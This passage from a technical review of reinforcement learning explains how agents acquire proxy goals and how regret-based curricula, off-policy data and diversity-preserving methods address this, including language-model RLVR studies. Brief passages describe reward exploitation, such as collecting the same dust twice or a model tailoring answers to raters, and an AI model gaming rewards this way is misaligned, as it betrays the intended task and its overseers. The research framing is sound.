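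Explore-Go's results on other tasks vary. In a first-person maze game, agents trained with four possible goal positions and tested with fourteen did much better with Explore-Go. On two simulated robot tasks, agents that received exact positions improved slightly, possibly by chance, and agents that received images clearly improved on only one task. Of the 16 Procgen games, 11 showed no significant difference, two may have got worse, and three may have improved. In those three, the scene changes even if the player hardly moves. Most of the other tasks involve reaching a place. As in the earlier exploration studies, the researchers measured only scores.

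Agents with memory need extra care. In the maze game, Weltevrede and colleagues cleared the agent's memory after the exploration phase, as if the episode had begun there. In the Frozen T-Maze, doing the same would erase the signal, so the agent could only guess which exit to take.

### Training for the worst case

Designers can also choose whole environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. For a policy π in a level θ, with V for the average return, it is

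$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

The corridor sweeper has a regret of 0.4 in its building. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Training can instead minimise the agent's regret on a mix that a second program, the adversary, chooses to make that regret as large as possible.

The difference matters when distinguishing levels are rare. If a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese lies in the top left corner in 99% of its mazes, a policy of always running to the corner falls short of the best average return by at most 0.01. By the theorem about average return described earlier, this policy can therefore count as good enough. The theorem also shows that if a share β of the levels after training is C-distinguishing, such a policy can fall short of the best return by more than βC.

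In a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, the same mouse has a regret of up to 1, however rare such mazes are. The adversary can fill the mix with those mazes, so the mouse does badly on the worst mix. According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every mix of levels from the same space, including the one it meets after training. Because the policy observes which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Such a policy's regret is therefore at most ε on every mix.

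The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot observe everything that matters. When two levels look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can act optimally in both. An adversary can keep choosing such pairs, and the agent then has no incentive to reduce any regret smaller than this unavoidable amount.

An adversary that only looked for low returns would not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, around 80% of the mazes it kept had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. Agents trained this way failed even in ordinary mazes. A regret-based adversary drops unsolvable mazes because their regret is zero.

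### How the adversary picks levels

No program can check every possible level, so the adversaries in these experiments keep a store of 4,096 levels. Prioritised level replay sometimes draws new levels from the ordinary training mix and estimates the agent's regret on them. At other times it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. The levels with the highest estimated regret stay in the store. ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also randomly edits the levels it has just used, such as by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new versions if their estimated regret is high.

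To calculate regret exactly, the program needs the best possible return, which a shortest-path algorithm can find in a small maze. In complex environments the exact calculation isn't feasible because it requires the optimal policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out, so practical methods use substitutes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both the exact calculation and a substitute that subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there.

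This substitute doesn't detect the robot's problem. The robot's best shift ever earned 0.6 and its average is 0.6, so its estimated regret is zero. Even using the exact regret, 0.4, would only make the same building come up more often, and the robot would sweep the corridor each time, because regret determines which levels the agent trains in but not what it does there. It would help more if the adversary could choose a building without a corridor. A robot that ruins carpets scores −1 there when 1 is possible, so its exact regret is 2, and the substitute would also detect this after a single careful shift by luck.

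*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a different score, which favours levels the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. A level where the proxy always fails would rank low on that score too.

### Cheese in the corner

The main experiment uses 13 by 13 mazes and trains each agent with PPO for 200 million steps. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method trained it to go for the cheese when the share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The adversaries achieved this by selecting distinguishing mazes far more often than those mazes appeared in the ordinary mix. ACCEL with exact regret worked in this game and two others at every positive share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

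The proxy goal survived in several cases. Each of the weaker methods failed when distinguishing levels made up too small a share of training, because prioritised replay can repeat such a level only after drawing one. Some agents that usually found the cheese still missed it in certain parts of a maze. In another test, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only within a certain distance of the corner. Ordinary training did badly whatever that distance was, and the regret-based methods succeeded only in some cases.

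Estimated regret failed most clearly in a keys-and-chests game like the one Langosco and colleagues used. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely gets a high return by luck when there are only 3 chests, so the best return so far is too low a benchmark for estimating regret. ACCEL, which makes more of the levels it scores highly, then did worse than ordinary training.

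How prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations also matters. In a third game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the observation marked the dish's position six times but the cheese's only once. When the researchers marked the dish only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Each additional marking made ordinary training more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish, while the regret-based methods stayed about as robust.

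### Learning from another policy's data

Instead of changing where the robot trains, designers can give it recordings of shifts by a human or another robot. The standard correction for such data, described earlier, is called importance weighting. With π for the learner's policy and μ for the one that collected the data, it gives the learner averages under its own policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,r(a)\Big]=\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,r(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]$$

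For an episode with H decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) sets out. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

This product can vary widely when the policies differ. Suppose the recorded policy chooses evenly between two actions at every step, while the learner chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each decision multiplies the weight by either 1.8 or 0.2. After H decisions, the average weight is still 1, but the average of its square is 1.64 to the power H, so the variance is about 140 after ten decisions and 55 billion after fifty. Meanwhile, a typical weight shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per decision, so nearly all recorded episodes barely affect the result and a few extremely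 rare ones determine it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode, at a rate that depends on how far apart the two policies are.

Researchers who train language models face this problem even when they intend to learn on-policy, because the samples often come from a slightly older version of the model. *RAPID* (2025) reports that capping the weights was crucial to stop them from growing out of control over a whole answer. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026), Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues say that dropping the weights altogether often gives stronger algorithms. They explain that training then moves towards a more conservative policy than its stated objective implies.

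The human's recordings would show the robot what careful cleaning earns, so it would no longer depend on luck to find out. But even with perfect weights, which would remove the noise and give it the exact gradient, the robot would still climb slowly out of the corridor.

### What the data have to cover

Theorists measure whether a dataset is good enough with the concentrability coefficient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it, in essence, as

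$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

where π* is the best policy and d(s, a) is how often a policy is in state s and takes action a there. Treat a whole shift as one decision. If a human cleans the rooms carefully in half of all shifts, C* is 2. If the data come from a corridor sweeper that does so once in 100,000 shifts, C* is 100,000. The survey cites a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) that the number of samples sufficient to learn a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to C*. If the recorded policy never cleans a room carefully, C* is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. Steier adds the qualification "without further assumptions", which leaves room for prior knowledge, for example that these rooms resemble rooms in another building.

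This condition concerns only what the best policy does, so data can meet it and still leave out a loss. Suppose the designers lower the reward for careful room cleaning to 0.6, so that the corridor is as good as anything else. Recordings of corridor shifts alone then have a C* of 1, the lowest possible value. The theory correctly implies that the robot can learn from them to earn 0.6, but they contain no information about carpets.

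*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a stricter condition, which requires the data to cover every distribution of states that any policy under consideration could produce. Data that met this condition for a wide range of policies would include carpets. But *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, lists a case in which the data cover all policies and the learner can represent the value of each one, yet no algorithm can learn from a reasonable amount of data. Learning becomes feasible in that case if the data come from a policy that acted in the environment, rather than from an arbitrary collection of separate steps.

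Recordings of a careful human would show the missed gain but not the −1, because a careful human never drives the brush over a carpet. If the robot's network overrated that action, the recordings would not correct it, just as Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents kept their overestimates until they could play for themselves. The designers would have to add recordings of careless shifts or let the robot practise.

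### Where the distinguishing situation comes from

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran their experiments with no distinguishing levels in the ordinary training mix. Prioritised replay then had no such levels to replay, and ACCEL failed as long as its edits changed only the walls and the mouse's starting point. When the edits could also move the cheese, ACCEL agents learned to go for it. Moving the cheese at random was enough, so the program needed no information about the proxy. But this depended on the researchers having written an edit that moved the cheese. If the equivalent program for the robot could rearrange furniture but never remove a corridor, it could run for years without producing a building that exposes the robot's proxy goal.

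Explore-Go and recordings have the same limit. Explore-Go's exploration policy can enter a room only if the door opens, and recordings show carpets only if somebody has worked on carpets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels, for example in a simulator, once they have identified them. For cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they point to other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

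They also assume that the reward is correct in those levels, while acknowledging that rewards often go wrong in unusual cases. An adversary makes this assumption riskier because it favours levels where much more reward is available than the agent currently collects. If the designers measured cleaning by the dust in the robot's bin, a building where the robot could easily collect the same dust twice would have very high regret, and the adversary would keep choosing that building until the robot had learned to do so.

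## Language models trained on their own outputs

When designers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they write or collect the prompts, which are the questions and tasks the model answers. The model produces the rest of its training data, because the reward rates only answers that the model has written.

### From prompt to update

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. The state is the prompt x plus the unfinished answer, and the action is the next token. The policy gives the probability of each possible next token in that state, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

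In each round of training, the trainer draws a batch of prompts and the model writes several answers to each, often eight or sixteen. Each finished answer receives a score, which may come from a second model that predicts human preferences or from a program that checks the result. Researchers call the latter approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The update raises or lowers each answer's probability as in the bandits, usually with the average score of the prompt's answers as the baseline. The updated model writes the answers in the next round.

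Suppose the model uses a particular solution to a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt comes up in twenty rounds with eight answers each, the probability that this solution ever appears is 1.6%. If it never appears, its reward has no effect, and its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other answers. When all eight answers to a prompt fail, each answer's reward equals the group average, so with that baseline the model learns nothing from them.

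### Where the text comes from

Nie separates the source of the states from the source of the signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to continue text that somebody else wrote, and the signal is the correct next token. In reinforcement learning, the states come from the model and the signal is a reward. On-policy distillation combines the two: the model, as the student, writes part of an answer, and a teacher model shows how to go on from there. The losses of the two methods without a reward look alike except for the distribution of states:

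$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}}=-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid s)\big],\qquad L_{\text{distillation}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}}\big[D(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

Here y* is the correct next token, π_T is the teacher, and D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Nie tested this account on a model with 600 million parameters. Its training task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two other tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, measured whether it kept abilities the training did not target. The table gives the share of correct answers.

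| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Mild fine-tuning | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Aggressive fine-tuning | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Distillation from the aggressively fine-tuned model | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |

Aggressive fine-tuning made the model worse at everything, including mathematics, yet a student that learned from this damaged model beat it on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that the teacher's feedback on the student's next steps was still useful, while the student avoided the bad states that the teacher's own answers led to. The student might also have changed less from the base model, but the text of both models had drifted almost equally far from the base model's by Nie's crude measure, which used word features.

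The source of the states was not all that mattered, since mild fine-tuning on other people's text gave the best mathematics score. The student's GSM8K score fell to 0.040 when the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, without short continuations. The study used one small model and one training task, so it supports a hypothesis more than a general rule.

Reinforcement learning improved mathematics and left the other abilities almost intact, which fits Nie's view of it as a local improvement procedure.

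*Large Language Model Post-Training* separates common from rare behaviour with a threshold ε. A behaviour is in the model's effective support if the model reaches the state s and takes the action a there often enough:

$$\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi)=\{(s,a):\ d^{\pi}(s,a)\ge\epsilon\}$$

Training can add new behaviour to this set, shift probability within it, or remove behaviour from it. According to the survey, on-policy learning mainly shifts probability within the set. Useful behaviour that the model almost never produces has to be introduced by other means, such as exploration, hints in the prompt or earlier training on outside data. Many developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning and then apply reinforcement learning.

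The boundary is not sharp. If training makes one unusual token more likely early in an answer, the model can produce whole lines of reasoning that it could not produce before. The survey proposes a way to sort methods but runs no test of its own, and whoever applies it must choose the value of ε.

### Older samples and a rare best answer

Sampling new answers after every update is expensive, so developers often write a large batch and train on it for many updates. Wang and colleagues, whose bandit result came up earlier, analysed this for a softmax policy over K options. Let S be the number of updates per batch, π₀ the policy that wrote the batch, J₀ its average reward, and π the policy as it now stands. With unlimited samples, each update changes the score of option a by

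$$\Delta\theta(a)=\eta\,\big[\pi_0(a)\,r(a)-J_0\,\pi(a)\big]$$

If S is 1, π equals π₀, and this is the score equation from before. With a larger S, training approaches the reward-weighted probabilities π₀(a)r(a)/J₀ described earlier. If it gets close enough to them, the best option becomes more probable in every round.

In the long run, S makes little difference. For any fixed S, the shortfall from the best reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of updates. When the best option started with a probability of 0.9, the learning curves for different values of S mostly overlapped. When it started at 0.7 and the updates were larger, the learners with older data lagged at first and then caught up.

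Older data help when the best option starts out improbable. If its starting probability is x and there are at least three options, on-policy learning needs at least on the order of

$$x^{-(K-1)}$$

updates, because the best option's probability first falls to about x^(K−1) while the second-best option takes over. With S of about 1/x, the number of updates is at most on the order of (1/x) log(1/x). For three options and x = 0.001, that is a million updates against about 7,000, ignoring constants. In a simulation with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 for all the rest, the on-policy learner soon reached the 0.7 option and stayed there for a long period. A learner with S = 512 made steady progress to the best one.

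These results cover bandits with positive rewards and one best option, and they assume unlimited samples. A real batch may not contain the rare answer, as with the robot's batch of 100 shifts. If a model gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 3,000 attempts at a prompt for a 95% chance of producing it, far more than the usual eight.

### Equally rewarded behaviours

A program that checks answers usually gives every correct one the same reward, however the model found it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse training under such a reward in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a mixture of N fixed behaviours. Behaviour i has a score η_i, a weight w_i given by the softmax of the scores, and an average reward r_i on the training prompts. The scores follow the score equation, with w_i as the probability and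 r_i − R̄ as the advantage, where R̄ is the mixture's average reward. As in a bandit with exact gradients, every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight.

They also prove that, among the behaviours that share the highest reward, one with more weight at the start keeps gaining on one with less. To see why, let v_i = e^(−η_i), which is small for likely behaviours, and let Z be the sum of e^(η) over all behaviours. Then

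$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\frac{r_i-\bar R}{Z}$$

Two behaviours with the same reward have the same right-hand side, so the difference c = v_j − v_i never changes. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j}=\frac{v_j}{v_i}=1+\frac{c}{v_i}$$

As long as some worse behaviour keeps a little weight, v_i falls and the ratio grows. Suppose two fully successful behaviours start with weights of 50% and 25%, and a failing one has the remaining 25%. By the time the failing behaviour is down to 1.6%, the successful ones have 82% and 16%, so their ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 5:1.

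Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up with all the probability. In their idealised model it does. The updates never change the sum of all the scores, so as the scores of the failing behaviours fall without limit, some other score has to rise without limit. The constant difference c caps the score of every successful behaviour except the leader and any tied with it at the start, so the leader's score must rise without limit.

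A correct reward can therefore turn a small initial preference for a proxy goal into a large one. If the proxy and the intended goal do equally well on all the training prompts, whichever was more likely at the start becomes dominant. The fixed behaviours are a simplification, since training one behaviour in a real network also changes others.

### Alice and Bob

Their experiment with two behaviours shows what can happen when one gets more reward than the other. They put a label, A or B, in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions. One behaviour, named Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and the other, Bob, does the opposite. Each answer begins with the behaviour's name, so the researchers could see which one the model had chosen. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of both, a one-billion-parameter model chose each name about half the time.

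They then applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model soon chose Alice every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B instead produced the same pattern with the labels reversed. The questions under the two labels were the same, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed.

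The probability of Alice doubled, but accuracy did not change in proportion. The researchers attribute this to their tests, in which the model always chose its most probable token, so small imbalances between the names had large effects. In preliminary tests with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

Refusing under label B never reduced the model's reward, because no training prompt had that label. More varied answers to the prompts with label A would not have helped, just as more exploration could not have led an agent to a misplaced coin in CoinRun's original levels. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which only failed to learn something, this model became worse through training at a task it could already do. The network carried its choice of name over from label A to label B.

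The pattern held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the labels were replaced with two sets of questions that really differed. The construction is still artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues stress, because they built the link between answering under one label and refusing under the other into the model beforehand. The experiment shows that rewards can select a package of behaviours based on the part that training tests, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such packages.

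### How much variety disappears

If likely answers gain on equally good but less likely ones, a model should end up with fewer ways of being right. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this on five kinds of problem with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that neighbouring points differ. Their checker reports whether an answer is correct and also which solution it is. If q_c is the share of the correct answers that use solution c, the probability that two correct answers differ is

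$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

This measure does not rise merely because the model is right more often, as a count of different solutions would. Training a model with three billion parameters using three algorithms lowered variety in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. On Python programming, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

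Large commercial models also vary their answers little. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, coloured each of 128 graphs correctly in all eight attempts, but produced only 1.16 different colourings per graph on average. On Python problems with several hundred solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four of them. These tests cover only finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training removed the variety.

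In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could measure the effect of each post-training stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, published a copy of the model after each stage. For each prompt, the researchers had the model write 16 answers and measured how much these differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety. Preference optimisation is training on pairs of better and worse answers.

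| Model line | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (learned from two teachers' reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (learned from broader sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The models lost most of their variety while learning from text written by people or other models. In the Think and Instruct lines, reinforcement learning came after most of this loss, so it had less variety left to remove. But RL-Zero started with all of the base model's variety and kept nearly all of it, which is a serious objection to blaming self-generated data for the lack of variety in finished models.

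The two studies measure different things, however. Karouzos and colleagues compared the meaning of final answers, including wrong ones, after removing the reasoning. With this method, two different routes to the same number would look almost identical, and a loss of variety can mean fewer mistakes. On a programming test, only 38% of the loss came from narrowing among the correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. GSM8K was also a large exception to their averages, with reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removing 37% of the base model's variety. The amount of training may matter too, since d'Aliberti and colleagues made eight passes over 384 problems of each type, while the Olmo models trained on about 105,000 prompts.

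### Problems the model stops solving

Lost variety becomes a loss of ability when a model's remaining approach does not work on a problem. If p is the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability of solving it at least once in k attempts, which researchers write as Pass@k, is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with seven billion parameters for twenty passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average Pass@1 on two difficult tests, which measures how often a single attempt is correct, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%. Its Pass@256, which measures how often at least one of 256 attempts is correct, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model had lost the ability to solve some problems that it could previously solve with enough attempts.

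Chen and colleagues attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further updates on that problem cannot raise Pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. By the end of training, the model solved 64% of the problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

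They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although a larger number stopped being solvable. On-policy training can therefore add abilities that the model almost never showed before, which is a reason not to read the survey's conclusion too strictly.

One version of their experiment suggests how. They updated the model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong, and its Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Each wrong answer scored −1, and they did not subtract the group average, which would have canceled that score. The updates could therefore only make the sampled answers less likely, so the probability had to go to other answers, including ones the model had not written. A high baseline in a bandit similarly drives the learner away from a mediocre option. But the updates don't favor correct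 answers, so the probability may go to other wrong ones.

### Attempts to preserve variety

Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that gives most weight to problems with no successes and drops those the model solves often. On MinervaMath, a set of difficult science and math problems, the method kept Pass@256 at 81.1%, compared with 80.9% for the base model and 72.4% for a plain policy gradient method. Its Pass@1 was 37.1%, above the base model's 24.4% but 2.3 points below that of the best competing method. Stopping training early also helped. One competing method had a Pass@256 of 79.4% after five passes and 77.9% after twenty, though its Pass@1 was about three points lower after five.

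A higher sampling temperature makes a model's answers more random during training by flattening the token probabilities. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this only postpones the loss of randomness, and accuracy stops improving once the randomness is gone.

Other researchers change the reward. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a modified reward from a theory of why variety collapses. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists methods that add rewards or penalties based on how likely an answer is, how far its numerical representation lies from those of other answers, or how many tokens it shares with them. A model might score well on some of these measures by rewording the same solution. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's variety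 of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one correct example of each solution the first time the model finds it. Alongside the ordinary updates, they train the model on the stored examples B_x for each prompt x, giving each the same weight:

$$L_{\text{replay}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|B_x|}\sum_{c\in B_x}\frac{\log\pi_\theta(e_c\mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

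Here e_c is the stored example of solution c and |e_c| is its length in tokens. A solution the model found once gets as much practice as one it finds every time, so the amount of training an answer receives no longer depends on how likely the model is to produce it. In a model with half a billion parameters, this raised the probability of solving a problem within eight attempts by 90% compared with ordinary training, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model found them preserved less variety.

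When the problems were changed after training, for example by removing one of the colours or a recipe ingredient, models trained with replay were more likely to still have a valid answer among their original eight. This result is the closest to the concern about proxies, because it shows that solutions with equal reward in training can differ in value once the situation changes.

An alternative is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. This kept more variety than replay on the Python and recipe problems, where the starting model already had plenty of variety. But averaged over three kinds of problem, it was less accurate than replay for the same amount of variety. The penalty can preserve only the variety the starting model has, and replay is limited to solutions the model has sampled at least once. A solution the model never samples would have to come from text from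 another source.

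## Whether longer training removes the proxy

Designers who have no outside data to add could keep training. If a proxy goal earns less reward than the agent could get, some change in its behaviour would raise its reward, and training searches for such changes. The softmax robot with two options seems to support this, since with exact gradients it eventually leaves the corridor. Perhaps a proxy survives only when training stops too early.

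### The argument that enough training works

Thane Ruthenis makes a general form of this argument in the forum post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. Ruthenis explained to DragonGod (*All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*) that a wrapper-mind is a general-purpose problem-solving algorithm attached to a fixed measure of value. The post argues that any process that keeps correcting an agent according to a reward pushes the agent towards being a wrapper-mind for that reward.

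A proxy agrees with the reward in some environments but not in others. If training moves the agent through enough different environments, the proxy will fail in at least one, and training will correct the agent there. Training also weakens side goals when the agent has barely enough time or resources to succeed, because anything it uses for another goal makes it fail. If the robot's battery lasted just long enough to clean one room, sweeping the corridor first would leave the room unfinished. The more a side goal distracts the agent, the more training weakens it.

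If training had unlimited variety and left no loss, only the pursuit of the reward would survive. Ruthenis does not expect real training to get that far and accepts that trained agents may well end up with wrong goals, but claims that their goals move closer to the reward as training becomes more varied.

A critic in the comments replied that this claim is nearly a tautology. If an agent still has a proxy after long training, a defender can always say the training was too short or not varied enough, so no result could count against the claim.

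The critic also questioned what it means when updates stop. Ruthenis describes training as a search for agents that need no further correction. An agent that pursues the reward fits that description, but so does one that has stopped exploring. The gradient formula for several decisions in a row leads to the same conclusion, because the update vanishes both when nothing better is available and when the agent never goes where something better is available. Another commenter said the post's claim was about a "perfect-exploration limit".

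### A boat race and a chess program

The critic's main point is that an agent's feedback depends on its own behaviour as well as on the reward function. Gradients that the agent would receive only if it acted differently do not change it. So the reward function alone does not determine which goal training will produce.

The critic's first example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Early in training, the boat happens to circle in a lagoon and scores points. The reward makes circling more likely, and a circling boat rarely reaches the finish line, so it gets little reward for finishing races. The corridor keeps the robot out of the rooms in the same way. But as Ruthenis noted, the actual game rewards hitting certain objects, so the circling boat was collecting the reward the designers had specified.

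The second example is hypothetical and uses MuZero, a program that learned to play chess by planning with its own model of the game. Suppose somebody continues its training with a new reward, which is 1 whenever it sends its king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns and 0 otherwise. MuZero has learned to protect its king, so it avoids the positions that lead up to the reward. If the king's walk takes four moves, and the trained policy makes each with a probability of one in a thousand, an attempt succeeds once in a trillion times. Planning doesn't help much, because MuZero's search follows the moves that the same policy suggests. The old habit would therefore keep the agent away from its new reward, unlike the preferences that earlier training left in the experiments by Brown and Young.

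The critic also imagined a language model that adds notes to its training texts, stores them in a database and later reads from it. If the model happens to retrieve one internet joke too often early on, it writes more text like that joke, and the database fills up with such text. Ruthenis found this an odd case because the model can effectively rewrite its own training data.

Ruthenis and the critic then discussed a version of the boat race in which only winning counts, but the boat has learned to turn one circle before each win. Winning reinforces everything the boat did, including the circle. Ruthenis argued that training would still remove the habit if a quicker win brings more reward. The circles would vary in size, and smaller ones would earn slightly more, so training would shrink them until they disappeared. The critic agreed that this is true in theory, but added that no real training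 run ever converges.

Ruthenis has the stronger argument in this case. Every race includes a circle, so every race provides evidence about circles, and each slightly smaller circle is an improvement. The corridor robot's shifts, by contrast, contain no evidence about rooms. No behavior between staying in the corridor and cleaning rooms carefully earns more than 0.6, because a robot that has just started going into rooms ruins carpets. Longer training is good at removing habits that can shrink gradually while the reward rises at each step, but much worse at removing habits that the agent can give up only by first losing reward.

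### Whether capable agents must be curious

Ruthenis accepted the point about exploration but replied that it would matter less for highly capable agents. An agent that finds strategies as unusual as inventing a new technology must have explored a lot, so it would tend to find the better behaviour too. Designers who wanted a boat-racing agent with general abilities would have to train it on races in space, races with realistic controls or strange rules, and tasks in which it wins by designing the fastest boat or training the best pilot. "Win the race" is the only goal that earns reward in all of them. The chess program gets no reward at all after the change, so it does not improve at anything. According to this argument, training too narrow to remove a proxy is also too narrow to produce a capable agent.

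The critic made three replies. The first is that even if an agent that pursues the reward gets somewhat more practice at solving problems, this doesn't show that an agent must pursue the reward to become capable. Skill at solving problems is useful for almost any goal, so an agent with a proxy goal would acquire it too.

A sensible agent in the real world explores selectively, because most of what it could try is useless and some of it is dangerous. Its existing goals influence what it chooses to explore.

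The critic also doubted that training would become varied enough in time. If removing every proxy took a trillion episodes, an agent that settled on a proxy in its first million would have developed with the wrong goal for most of its training. Constantly changing the environment could also prevent the agent from settling on any consistent behaviour.

Ruthenis's argument works best for missed gains. Exploration good enough to make an agent capable must find ways of earning more reward, and entering the rooms is one such way for the robot. The argument is weaker for unseen losses. If careful room cleaning earned only 0.6, a robot searching for higher reward would have no reason to enter the rooms, and it could become arbitrarily capable without learning about carpets. A robot curious about novelty for its own sake would still enter them, but an agent does not need that kind of curiosity to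 score well on its training tasks.

The link between ability and exploration is also weaker in language models, because they acquire much of their ability from human-written text before any reinforcement learning starts. A model can therefore be capable without having explored much. However, designers who train a model on very many kinds of task do what Ruthenis recommends, and they don't need to rely on the model's curiosity because they choose the prompts.

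### Small differences in every episode

Alignment researchers have also argued about whether an agent ends up pursuing reward itself or the task that brought it the reward. Some hold that incomplete exploration can leave the agent with a goal other than reward. In the agent's first episodes, completing the task and getting reward almost always go together, so the agent may come to pursue the task, the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. If the agent then rarely enters situations where one happens without the other, training does not change its goal.

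The main objection is that an agent can keep a proxy this way only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly in all ordinary situations, and rewards seldom do. If people rate a language model's answers, for example, the model can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like than by giving a good answer. The agent then meets the difference in every episode without exploring, so training keeps pushing it towards reward. The objector conceded that incomplete exploration could protect a goal other than reward if reward and task agree almost everywhere and differ only in a few extreme situations.

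The pressure from longer training works against any goal that earns less reward, including the intended goal if the reward is slightly wrong. It therefore helps against a proxy only if the reward is correct.

The pressure against the proxy depends on how often a difference in reward shows up and how large it is. The robot gets 1.6 less reward for a shift in which it ruins a carpet than for a shift in the corridor. If this happens in one shift out of a thousand, the average loss is 0.0016 per shift, the same as if the proxy earned 0.0016 less than the intended goal in every shift. But the robot can reduce the first loss by going into fewer rooms, which leaves the proxy intact, whereas it can reduce the second only by giving up the proxy.

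Small differences that occur everywhere are therefore harder to avoid, but they still change behaviour slowly. Under the two-option formula, the better behaviour takes about 4,150 time units to rise from a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 when the gap is 0.0016, and 17 when the gap is 0.4. An agent that learns from samples also has to detect the gap. If the reward per shift has a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent needs almost 200,000 shifts of each behaviour before the 0.0016 gap is as large as the standard error of its estimate.

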